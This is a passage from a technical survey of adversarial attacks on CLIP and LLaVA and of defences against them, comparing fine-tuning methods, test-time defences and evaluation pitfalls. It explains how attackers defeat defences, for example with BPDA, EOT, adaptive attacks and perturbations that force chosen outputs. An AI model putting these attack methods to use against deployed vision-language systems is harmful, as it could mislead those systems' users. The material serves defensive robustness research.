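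FARE-4's small lead over TeCoA-4 at 4/255 is less convincing. It depends on PCAM, a two-class set of medical images on which even the original CLIP scored only 52.0%. FARE-4 scored 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under attack, which is what a model would score if it assigned nearly every image to the same class, and no attack can lower such a score much. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE-4 and 30.9% for TeCoA-4.

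The survey by Fu and Zhang shows the same pattern in the smaller ViT-B/32. Averaged over their nine datasets, the original CLIP had 59.6% clean accuracy and 2.4% robust accuracy at 1/255. FARE had 46.6% and 17.8%, while TeCoA had 33.9% and 21.1%. TeCoA's robust accuracy was therefore 3.3 points higher than FARE's, but its clean accuracy was almost 13 points lower.

### Choosing the training budget

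Training with a larger perturbation budget forces the encoder to give nearly the same embedding to a wider range of altered images. It must then ignore any detail that an attacker could add or erase within that budget, including details that distinguish similar classes. This may be why FARE-4 lost little accuracy on clean images of broad categories and more on finer ones. Accuracy fell by 3 points on STL-10, which has ten common classes such as ships and birds, 14 points on car models and 21 points on flowers.

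Fineness explains only part of the drop in accuracy. On satellite images, which look quite unlike ImageNet's photographs, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. Difference from the training images probably matters too, and a different training set might reduce that part of the drop. Later methods try other training sets, and also change the captions or train against attacks from the start.

The first gains in robustness require the smallest loss of clean performance. In LLaVA, replacing the original CLIP with FARE-2 lowered the clean score by 5.1 points and raised the score under attack at 4/255 by 19.1. Moving from FARE-2 to FARE-4 lowered the clean score by another 6.1 points and raised the score under attack by only 6.2. The smaller ViT-B/32 lost clean accuracy quickly as the training budget grew. Its average on the 13 datasets was 64.1% before fine-tuning, 60.5% after FARE with a budget of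 1/255, and 48.6% with 4/255. But the version trained at 1/255 kept only 2.9% accuracy against attacks at 4/255, compared with 21.9% for the version trained at 4/255.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also affects the balance. A rate ten times higher raised the robust accuracy of this 4/255 version on ImageNet from 14.8% to 20.2% and lowered its clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate to preserve CLIP's ability to handle new classes.

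The best budget depends on how often a system will face attacks. Judging by LLaVA's average scores, FARE-2 beats the original CLIP if more than about 21% of images are attacked at 4/255, and FARE-4 beats FARE-2 only if about half are. Few systems face attacks that often. These thresholds assume that every lost point does equal harm, but a slightly worse caption matters much less than an output that sends the user to a fraudulent website. A developer who worries mainly about targeted attacks could therefore reasonably choose FARE-4 even if attacks are rare.

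## Changing the captions, data and scale of adversarial fine-tuning

A developer using TeCoA or FARE has several choices besides the size of the perturbation. Later methods keep the same training loop but change the targets that attacked images must match, the texts that guide the attack, or the training images. One project uses the loop throughout CLIP's training. All of these methods defend against pixel perturbations.

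### Keeping the original model's answers

Two methods from 2024 added penalties to TeCoA. As Xing and colleagues describe it, PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning) penalises differences between the fine-tuned model's class probabilities for an attacked image and two references: the original CLIP's probabilities for the same attacked image, and the fine-tuned model's own for the clean image. TGA-ZSR (text-guided attention for zero-shot robustness) uses the text embedding of the correct class to map which parts of an image matter, and penalises shifts in this map away from the original CLIP's.

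Both methods still train towards a single correct class for each image. A photograph of a cat should match "cat", and the main loss ignores whether the model finds "dog" more plausible than "lorry". Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, replaced the correct class with the original CLIP's own probabilities for the clean image. Their loss for a clean image x and its attacked version z is

$$L_{\text{AGFT}}=-\sum_{k} q_k(x)\,\log p_k(z),\qquad q_k(x)=\frac{e^{\gamma s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

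Here s_k(x) is the original model's similarity between x and the caption of class k, and p_k(z) is the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to class k for input z. PGD adjusts z to raise this loss.

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, softens the target. With γ = 1, the cat picture with similarities of 0.27 to "cat" and 0.24 to "dog" has a target of about 95% cat and 5% dog. With γ = 0.5, the target is about 82% cat and 18% dog. The fine-tuned model's own probabilities still use the ordinary temperature, so it matches the softened target when its two similarities differ by 0.015, half the original gap. The captions keep their order, but the model no longer has to be as confident under attack as CLIP was on clean images.

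Cui and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested with 20 steps of PGD at 1/255. Their averages cover 15 datasets, including ImageNet. On the other 14, AGFT averaged 61.4% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under attack, compared with 56.5% and 38.3% for TeCoA and 66.7% and 6.6% for the original CLIP.

AGFT needs class names but no labels, and it inherits CLIP's mistakes. The original CLIP misclassified about 40% of ImageNet's clean test images. If its error rate is similar on the training images, many of AGFT's targets favour a wrong class. This may be why AGFT's clean accuracy on ImageNet (60.1%) is close to the original's (59.5%), while TGA-ZSR, which uses the labels, reached 71.0%. AGFT's lower ImageNet accuracy matters little to a developer who cares mainly about other classes.

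### Describing the picture instead of naming its class

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* changes the text that guides the attack. A class name covers only one object in a photograph, but other classification tasks may depend on the setting, colours or other objects. The paper's method, QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning), therefore uses a description of each ImageNet picture, which the vision-language model InternVL-2.5-8B writes in advance. Each description is about 50 words long, which is close to the limit of CLIP's text encoder.

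The loss adds these descriptions to FARE's. With φ for the fine-tuned image encoder, φ_org for the original one and ψ for the text encoder, the loss for image i in a batch is

$$\big\|\phi(z_i)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2\;-\;\lambda\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_j))/\tau}}$$

where t_i is the description of image i and λ is 10. The left-hand term is FARE's squared distance. The other term is large when the attacked image matches another picture's description better than its own.

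To see what each kind of attack damages, the researchers attacked 10,000 ImageNet pictures and measured cosine similarities in CLIP's embedding space.

| What the attack targets | Similarity to clean image | Similarity to class caption | Similarity to description |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Class captions (TeCoA) | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Image embedding (FARE) | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
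| Descriptions alone | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Image embedding and descriptions (QT-AFT) | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

TeCoA's attack leaves much of the image's match with the full description intact, so training on it gives a model less practice at protecting the other details in that description. But each attack does the most damage to roughly what it was designed to damage, and we can't tell from the table which attack produces the best training data.

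The fine-tuned models give better evidence. On CLIP ViT-B/16, under AutoAttack at 4/255, QT-AFT averaged 25.8% accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 22.4% for FARE and 21.8% for TeCoA. Its clean accuracy was 51.6%, slightly above FARE's 50.3%. With class names instead of descriptions in the same combined loss, accuracy was 23.3% under attack and 49.7% on clean images. About 0.9 points of QT-AFT's 3.4-point gain over FARE under attack therefore came from adding any text, and 2.5 from using descriptions rather than class names.

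It is less clear which words matter. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered the average under attack to 24.3%, and shuffling the words lowered it to 24.0%, but keeping only the nouns gave 25.6%, almost as high as with full captions. These results are hard to reconcile, since the nouns-only captions also have no adjectives or adverbs. Removing the nouns lowered the average to 23.2% but raised accuracy on textures, whose class names are adjectives such as "striped", from 14.6% to 20.8%. All the texture scores for QT-AFT are multiples of 1/96, which suggests a test on only 96 pictures, so the improvement may amount to six pictures.

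QT-AFT's advantage also shrank on the larger ViT-L/14. It had the best clean average (57.2%, against 54.5% for FARE), but under attack it averaged 24.7% and FARE 25.5%. FARE's lead under attack again depends on PCAM, the set of medical images, where it scored 48.0% both with and without an attack. Without PCAM, QT-AFT averages 24.3% under attack and FARE 23.5%.

### Attacking several descriptions of a class

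SAFT, the method in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, also uses richer text, but its text describes each class rather than each picture. It responds to a weakness in the usual training examples. The researchers took pictures of six kinds of animal and used PGD to lower their similarity to the standard caption "A photo of a {label}". That similarity fell for every picture, but similarity to language-model descriptions of the animal's appearance fell for only 64.8%. When the score also compared separate crops of the picture with the descriptions, it fell for only 28.6%, and some attacked pictures matched the right class better than before.

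This experiment measures similarity to the correct class, not classification errors, so it doesn't show how often the descriptions would have corrected the model's answer. It also doesn't provide a defence by itself, because an attacker who knows that a system uses descriptions can target them instead.

SAFT does exactly that during training. For each class, it keeps the five descriptions whose text embeddings are most similar to that of the class name, which is meant to remove false ones. PGD then lowers the image's average similarity to all five. If d₁ to d_K are the descriptions, this average is

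$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(\phi(z),\psi(d_k)\big)=\frac{\phi(z)}{\|\phi(z)\|}\cdot\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\psi(d_k)}{\|\psi(d_k)\|}\right)$$

The right-hand side shows that attacking the average is the same as attacking one fixed vector, the mean of the five text embeddings after each is scaled to length 1. The attack could therefore succeed while leaving the match with one of the five descriptions intact. SAFT changes the target so that it depends less on the wording of any one caption.

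The main experiments used ViT-B/32, trained on Tiny-ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet) with a loss that builds on TGA-ZSR's. On 15 other datasets, the version with descriptions from a language model averaged 35.4% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 1/255, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. Under AutoAttack, its lead shrank from 3.9 points to 1.2 (30.1% against 28.9%). Filtering the descriptions accounted for 1.7 points of the PGD result. Each epoch took about 40% longer than with TGA-ZSR and used nearly twice the memory.

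SAFT's lead over TGA-ZSR hardly grew when the test used captions other than the standard one. On three datasets, the lead was 6.4 points with the standard caption and at most 7.0 with any of 12 others, such as "a tattoo of the {label}". It should have grown more if training on one caption made a model robust only for that wording, so SAFT seems to help for some broader reason than the one its researchers give.

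A more serious doubt concerns the TGA-ZSR baseline. Xing and colleagues also trained TGA-ZSR on ViT-B/32, with ImageNet, and tested it at 1/255. Their version kept 37.9% accuracy under ten steps of PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. The SAFT paper reports 28.9% for TGA-ZSR under the same attack. The different training images seem unlikely to explain this gap. A sharp drop between two attacks with the same budget can be a sign of gradient masking or of a fault in a test program. Finding the cause would require running both papers' tests on the same weights. Until then, it is unclear how meaningful SAFT's lead over TGA-ZSR is.

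### Training on web images with CLIP's own loss

Xing and colleagues changed both the images and the objective in their method, AdvFLYP ("adversarially finetune like you pretrain"). CLIP learned from pictures and captions from the web, and they argue that fine-tuning it to classify ImageNet pictures pulls it away from that training. A preliminary test without attacks supports this. After fine-tuning on 100,000 clean ImageNet pictures, ViT-B/32's average accuracy on 14 other datasets fell from 62.0% to 60.5%. After fine-tuning on the same number of captioned web pictures, it was 62.1%.

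OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so Xing and colleagues sampled one million image–text pairs from the public collection LAION-400M. For each batch, PGD looks for perturbations that raise CLIP's contrastive loss:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}\big(\{(x_i+\delta_i,\,t_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

As in TeCoA, the weight update changes only the image encoder. Training the text encoder as well made the results worse.

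PGD has to optimise these perturbations together. In TeCoA, the loss for a picture depends only on that picture and a fixed list of class captions, so PGD can attack each picture separately. But the second half of CLIP's loss compares each caption with every image in the batch. If a batch contains a cat photograph and a dog photograph, PGD can raise the loss for the cat's caption by moving the cat image's embedding away from it or the dog image's embedding towards it. How much each change helps depends on the other, so PGD updates all N perturbations at each step using the gradient of the batch's total loss.

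Batch size therefore matters more than it does for TeCoA. Batches smaller than 256 gave poor results. Larger batches raised clean accuracy but reduced the gain in robustness, possibly because a joint attack on more images is harder to optimise in the two PGD steps used in training.

Web images are noisy, and attacks on them can badly distort their embeddings, so Xing and colleagues added two penalties. One, similar to PMG-AFT's penalty on probabilities, raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.9% to 37.4% and slightly lowered clean accuracy. The other keeps the embedding of an attacked image close to the embedding of the clean image and to the original model's embedding of the attacked image. It raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% and barely changed robustness.

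With both penalties, AdvFLYP's accuracy across 14 datasets averaged 55.8% on clean images, 39.2% under PGD and 37.7% under AutoAttack, at a perturbation size of 1/255. The corresponding averages were 51.4%, 33.8% and 32.2% for TeCoA, and 54.3%, 35.9% and 33.9% for PMG-AFT. FARE had the highest clean accuracy (59.5%) but only 21.0% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, however, PMG-AFT was well ahead of AdvFLYP, with 61.7% compared with 52.4% on clean images and 39.4% compared with 31.2% under PGD.

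Xing and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to following CLIP's original training. They also tried several mixtures of the old and new recipes, so their ablations can show more precisely where the improvement comes from.

| Training images | Text | Loss | Penalties | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class captions | Classification (TeCoA) | None | 32.2% |
| ImageNet | Class captions | Contrastive | None | 31.2% |
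| ImageNet | Class captions | Classification | Both | 33.9% |
| ImageNet | Generated descriptions | Contrastive | Both | 36.9% |
| Web | Web captions | Contrastive | None | 34.9% |
| Web | Web captions | Contrastive | Both | 37.7% |

The contrastive loss alone did not help. With class captions, it wrongly treats the identical captions of two pictures from the same class as mismatched, and a random batch of 256 ImageNet pictures contains about 33 such pairs. Using the contrastive loss with a separate description for each ImageNet picture gained 3.0 points over the classification recipe with the same penalties. Switching from ImageNet to web pictures added only 0.8 more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from text that describes the individual picture, which agrees with the QT-AFT result on a different model and at a larger budget.

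The amount of data also matters. With 100,000 web pairs instead of a million, AdvFLYP averaged 31.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than TeCoA fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Accuracy was still rising at a million pairs.

### Adversarial training from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Double Visual Defense*, training a new CLIP-style model, Delta-CLIP, on attacked images from the beginning. They used DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion image-caption pairs, with an equal mix of original and model-written captions. They first trained the text encoder on clean data and then froze it. They trained the image encoder with CLIP's contrastive loss on attacked images and a captioning loss.

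Attacking billions of images at full size would be very expensive, so they trained in three stages:

| Stage | Image size in pixels | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

For nearly 90% of training, the images had a ninth as many pixels as those used at the end. Training still took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI processors. The model processed 5.76 billion images in total, more than 2,000 times as many as in FARE's two epochs of ImageNet.

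On ImageNet, Delta-CLIP reached 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. TeCoA-4 reached 74.9% and 42.5%, while FARE-4 reached 70.8% and 35.4%. The gap was far wider on pictures unlike those used for fine-tuning. In identifying car models, Delta-CLIP was 88.0% accurate under attack, compared with 12.7% for FARE-4.

Adversarial fine-tuning can sharply reduce CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 70.8% of these pictures correctly. The adversarially fine-tuned versions, TeCoA-4 and FARE-4, scored 19.8% and 23.7%, drops of 51 and 47 points. Testing only on ImageNet would have missed most of this loss, because accuracy there fell by less than one point for TeCoA-4 and about five for FARE-4. Wang and colleagues think that both methods overfit to ImageNet.

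Delta-CLIP's score of 46.1% on ImageNet-A does not show that adversarial pretraining avoids half of the loss, because the choice of training data alone can account for a difference of this size. An ordinary ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, with no adversarial training, scored 46.5%. To isolate the effect of the attacks, Wang and colleagues would have needed to include a version of Delta-CLIP trained on clean images. Delta-CLIP is also a larger model (ViT-H/14) and receives larger images than TeCoA and FARE. Its advantage is still too big to dismiss, because more data and better clean accuracy do not bring robustness by themselves. OpenAI's ordinary CLIP model scored zero under attack on every dataset.

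Scale did not help everywhere. On satellite images, Delta-CLIP had only 37.8% clean accuracy and 5.0% under attack, less than half of FARE-4's 11.1%.

Wang and colleagues also built versions of LLaVA around Delta-CLIP. On COCO captions, the basic version scored 120.1 on clean images and 100.1 under attack at 4/255, compared with 106.8 and 52.8 for LLaVA with FARE-4. They trained another version on attacked images during instruction tuning, which raised the VQAv2 score under attack at 8/255 from 41.1 to 52.4 but lowered the clean score from 74.8 to 69.5. When they trained LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder the same way, the model broke down completely, so adversarial training of the language model does not seem to be a substitute for a robust encoder.

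When Wang and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 to force their most robust models to output a chosen sentence, parts of that sentence became visible in the picture. The PGD perturbations had apparently become typographic attacks because invisible changes were no longer enough. Wang and colleagues suggest adding typographic attacks to the training but did not test this.

### Fine-tuning with a few images per class

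At the other extreme, *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) used between one and 16 labelled images per class. Its method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, freezes CLIP's weights and trains small LoRA corrections of rank 2 in both encoders. The algorithm, as written, also reduces the computation needed for the attack, because all the images in a batch share one perturbation and the next batch starts from it instead of from zero.

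With 16 pictures per ImageNet class, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 gave 73.4% clean accuracy and 5.5% under PGD. With ten perturbation updates before each weight update, AdvCLIP-LoRA gave 67.0% and 57.6%. With a single picture per class, those figures fell to 42.9% and 22.4%, so a developer needs more than a few examples per class.

These scores look much better than TeCoA's or FARE's, but they aren't directly comparable, because Ghiasvand and colleagues trained on the same classes that they tested, whereas zero-shot methods must work on classes absent from the fine-tuning data. They also gave the budgets as "10" for training and "2" for PGD without naming a scale, and tested only with PGD and FGSM. The method may suit a developer with one fixed task, but it would first need to be tested with AutoAttack.

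### Which results can be compared

The table compares the zero-shot results. Each pair of figures gives average accuracy in per cent on clean images and under attack. The averages exclude the dataset used for fine-tuning, and the bottom row shows the new method introduced in each test.

| | AGFT test | AdvFLYP test | SAFT test | QT-AFT test | Delta-CLIP test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Probably ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (Delta-CLIP: ViT-H/14) |
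| Fine-tuning data | ImageNet | ImageNet (AdvFLYP: web) | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet (Delta-CLIP: web, from the start) |
| Attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack | AutoAttack | Two attacks from AutoAttack |
| Budget | 1/255 | 1/255 | 1/255 | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| Test datasets | 14 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 9 |
| Original CLIP | 66.7 / 6.6 | 62.0 / 0.1 | – | – | 72.7 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 56.5 / 38.3 | 51.4 / 32.2 | 43.1 / 23.6 | 43.3 / 21.8 | 47.8 / 23.3 |
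| FARE | – | 59.5 / 21.0 | 58.7 / – | 50.3 / 22.4 | 56.6 / 23.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 59.6 / 42.1 | 54.3 / 33.9 | 37.4 / 26.7 | 43.1 / 23.6 | – |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.9 / 40.0 | 53.3 / 0.1 | 54.6 / 28.9 | 51.1 / 10.3 | – |
| New method | 61.4 / 46.7 | 55.8 / 37.7 | 55.3 / 30.1 | 51.6 / 25.8 | 73.0 / 56.3 |

Figures are comparable only within a column, and in the last column not even Delta-CLIP's are like for like. AGFT's 46.7% and AdvFLYP's 37.7% don't show that AGFT is more robust, because AGFT was tested with a weaker attack and on partly different datasets. Results can differ widely even with the same attack and budget. On CIFAR-10, the original CLIP kept 10.3% accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack used by Cui and colleagues, but only 0.8% under the 10-step version used by Xing and colleagues. More steps should make an attack stronger, so some other setting, perhaps the step size, must have made the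 20-step attack weaker. A weak attack raises the measured robustness of every model in a column, though not necessarily by the same amount.

The older methods appear in several columns, so they can be compared more fairly. PMG-AFT was more robust than TeCoA in all four tests that included both, by 1.7 to 3.8 points, but its effect on clean accuracy varied from a gain of 3.2 points to a loss of 5.7. Rankings can also depend on the training data. In the SAFT paper, PMG-AFT became the most robust method when the models were fine-tuned for one epoch on full ImageNet instead of on Tiny-ImageNet, though SAFT's clean accuracy was over 8 points higher.

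Each new method performed best in its own developers' tests, and no column contains two of them. The changes are largely compatible. For example, a developer could use AGFT's soft targets with QT-AFT's descriptions on AdvFLYP's web images. It is unknown whether the gains would add up. They may well overlap, because several of these methods keep the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP in slightly different ways.

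## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

A weak attack makes a defence look strong. This may have happened with TGA-ZSR, whose robustness fell almost to zero under AutoAttack in the AdvFLYP tests. An attack can be weak because the researchers ran it with too few steps or a poor step size, or because of gradient masking.

### Obfuscated gradients and AutoAttack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for ordinary image classifiers, all from one conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for one form of gradient masking. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

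A defence can make gradients misleading to an attacker in several ways. If it rounds every colour value to a multiple of 32, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a small change, such as from 120 to 121, usually leaves the rounded value the same. If it adds random noise, each gradient reflects one random draw and may be wrong for the next. If it uses a long chain of computations, such as the many steps of a diffusion model, the gradient can shrink to almost zero or become too large to use.

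Even a change of scale can stop PGD. The cat picture has scaled scores of 27 for "cat" and 24 for "dog". Multiplying all the scores by another 100 doesn't change any answer, but the gap grows from 3 to 300. The probability of "dog" is then about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The model looks robust, although the same perturbations would fool it as before.

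AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, guards against such failures by running four different attacks:

1. **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss.
2. **APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio, and aims at one wrong class at a time.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
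4. **Square** makes random changes to square regions and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's scores, so obfuscated gradients can't stop it.

In its basic form, the loss in the second attack is

$$L_{\text{DLR}}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If "lorry" scores 20 in the cat example, the loss is −3/7. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −300/700, the same value, so rescaling no longer hides the gradient.

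An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works on that image. Suppose a model classifies ten clean images correctly, and three attacks give these invented results:

| Attack | Images fooled | Accuracy under this attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 1, 2, 7 | 70% |

The average accuracy is 63%, but the model classifies only images 8, 9 and 10 correctly under all three attacks, so robust accuracy is 30%. Attack C is the only one that makes the model misclassify image 7, even though it looks the weakest.

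### Attacking through a defence

AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks can still fail if a defence contains rounding or randomness. Researchers have a standard remedy for each.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles steps with no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real defence g on the image but replaces g with something simpler when computing the gradient. If g changes the image only slightly, the attacker can treat it as if it returned its input unchanged:

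$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Here f is the model behind the defence. In the rounding example, the attacker pretends that raising a colour value by one also raises the rounded value by one. This is wrong for most single steps but roughly right over a change of 32 levels, and the approximation gives the search a direction.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomness. The attacker runs the defence K times with different random draws r₁ to r_K and averages the gradients:

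$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g(x,r)))\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x,r_k))\big)$$

The resulting perturbation should work for most draws. Brown and colleagues used the same idea for their printed stickers. An attacker can combine the two methods, but each attack step then requires K runs of the defence, which takes a lot of compute if the defence is slow.

### Fine-tuned encoders under direct attack

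The defence in a fine-tuned encoder such as TeCoA or FARE is its weights. The encoder has no rounding or random step, so an attacker who follows gradients through the final weights attacks the whole defence. The main studies of fine-tuned encoders test them this way. Their attacks range from 20 steps of PGD (AGFT) to the two APGD attacks (FARE) to the full AutoAttack (AdvFLYP, SAFT and QT-AFT).

Moving from PGD to AutoAttack at 1/255 usually lowers accuracy by a few points, from 1.5 for AdvFLYP to 5.3 for SAFT in their own tests. But TGA-ZSR's accuracy collapses, so testing with PGD alone is not enough to show that a new method works.

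Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, tried another loss, from an attack by Carlini and Wagner (CW). With ten steps at 1/255, TeCoA's average accuracy over 16 datasets was 26.5% under PGD and 26.1% under CW, and FARE's was 20.0% and 20.9%. The two losses are about equally strong on average, but fewer images survive both attacks than survive the weaker one, unless both fool exactly the same images.

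These encoders are weaker than the published ones, so as baselines they understate what fine-tuning can achieve. Xing, Zhao and Sebe trained them on Tiny-ImageNet with only two attack steps, and the versions trained at 4/255 kept 10.0% (TeCoA) and 3.7% (FARE) accuracy under PGD at the same budget. The larger encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues trained kept about 32% under a stronger attack, though on a somewhat different set of datasets.

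### Test-time counterattack

Xing, Zhao and Sebe used those encoders as a reference point for test-time counterattack (TTC), which leaves CLIP's weights alone and alters each image before classifying it. The method depends on a side effect of PGD. When they added a little random noise to an attacked image, its embedding moved less than a clean image's did, which they call "false stability". TTC measures this movement as

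$$\tau=\frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

where φ is CLIP's image encoder and n is random noise. If τ is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and classifies the slightly noisy copy. Otherwise, it searches for a perturbation of at most 4/255 that moves the embedding as far as possible from its current position. FARE uses the same search to attack images during training. Here it serves as a defence, on the theory that the embedding is in the wrong place and almost any large move will help.

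TTC raised CLIP's average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered its clean accuracy from 61.5% to 59.8%. Random noise of the same size reached only 3.9% under attack, so the search was necessary for this gain. Clean accuracy dropped more on ImageNet, from 59.7% to 49.4%. Against attacks at 4/255, TTC needed five search steps instead of two. Its average accuracy under attack was then 20.6%, and clean ImageNet accuracy fell to 34.0%.

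The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but did not know about TTC. Xing, Zhao and Sebe acknowledge that adaptive attacks have defeated similar defences on older classifiers. They outline an adaptive attack on TTC, in which the attacker includes an approximate, one-step counterattack in the loss, but report no results for it. An attacker might also try to raise τ above 0.2, so that TTC never starts its search.

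### Stronger attacks by an uninformed attacker

Later work on such defences kept the same kind of attacker. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) state in *Beyond False Stability* that they ran 100 steps of PGD against undefended CLIP, at a budget of 4/255, and applied the defences afterwards. They found that false stability reverses under strong noise, which moves attacked images more than clean ones. Using this difference to decide when to apply TTC raised the average of clean and robust accuracy from 65.7% to 71.4% for a ViT-L/14. The difference nearly disappears in FARE and Delta-CLIP, so it reflects a weakness of ordinary CLIP that adversarial training removes.

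They also report 70.4% for the improved TTC under an attack with EOT. But the stated protocol implies that this attack also targeted undefended CLIP. If so, EOT had no randomness to average over, and the result is weak evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who knows it.

*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) showed that many of these defences fail even against an attacker who doesn't know about them if the perturbation budget grows. The table gives average accuracy over 12 datasets for CLIP ViT-B/32 under ten steps of PGD. AOM and Defend-CLIP average the embeddings of several noisy copies of an image and move the original embedding past that average. AOM does this for every image, and Defend-CLIP only for suspicious ones.

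| Budget | TTC | AOM | Defend-CLIP | ReACT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 62.6% | 50.6% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| 1/255 | 32.4% | 55.9% | 47.4% | 58.5% |
| 4/255 | 23.3% | 49.6% | 46.9% | 61.0% |
| 8/255 | 9.7% | 30.8% | 28.1% | 59.9% |
| 16/255 | 5.5% | 13.3% | 10.6% | 59.8% |

The older defences use a fixed correction, which is too weak for large perturbations and too strong for small ones. ReACT-CLIP adjusts the correction to each image. It measures how far weak noise and stronger noise each move the embedding, and calculates the relative increase r between the two. It then makes the noisy copies at a noise strength of 0.03 + 0.042r, so a larger r gives a larger correction. It also compares CLIP's predictions before and after mild changes to the image, which helps it avoid altering clean images.

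ReACT-CLIP's steady results also show a limit of the test. Under 100 steps of PGD on nine of the datasets, its accuracy was 59.0% at a budget of 1/255 and 64.3% at 16/255. True robustness can't rise with the budget, because an attacker allowed to change each pixel value by up to 16 levels can also change it by only one. The larger perturbations were easier to detect and correct, and the attacker had no reason to avoid detection. Even the AutoAttack results, between 57.9% and 60.8%, come from attacks on undefended CLIP.

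### Accuracy above the clean level

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, report an even stranger result. Their method, Directional Bias-guided Defense (DBD), makes 31 altered copies of an image by cropping, compressing, blurring and adding noise, and keeps the 16 with the most confident answers. If their embeddings all shift in nearly the same direction, DBD treats the image as attacked and moves its embedding 2.5 times the average shift:

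$$\hat{\phi}(x)=\phi(x)+2.5\cdot\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(\phi(x_i)-\phi(x)\big)$$

On ten datasets, CLIP ViT-B/16 with DBD averaged 67.8% accuracy on clean images and 93.8% on attacked ones. In classifying aircraft types, undefended CLIP was right on 27.1% of clean images, while CLIP with DBD was right on 71.9% of attacked ones.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues call the cause "label leakage". Suppose CLIP already mistakes one aircraft for another, and the researchers attack the picture anyway. PGD pushes the embedding further from the correct type. DBD detects the push, reverses it and overshoots, so the embedding can end up in the correct class. The direction of the push depends on the correct label, so the attack leaks information about that label to the defence. A real attacker would leave this picture alone, because CLIP already gets it wrong. When the team deliberately allowed the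 same leakage in a defence based on noisy copies, its measured accuracy reached 85.3% under attack at 16/255, although CLIP's clean accuracy was 66.5%. They therefore attack only pictures that CLIP classifies correctly.

A test by Liu, Chen and colleagues supports this explanation. When PGD pushed each image away from CLIP's own answer rather than from the true label, DBD's accuracy on aircraft was 26.3%, slightly below CLIP's clean accuracy. The average over six datasets was 66.8%, compared with 67.5% for clean images. DBD still undid most of the damage, but it no longer appeared to improve on clean accuracy.

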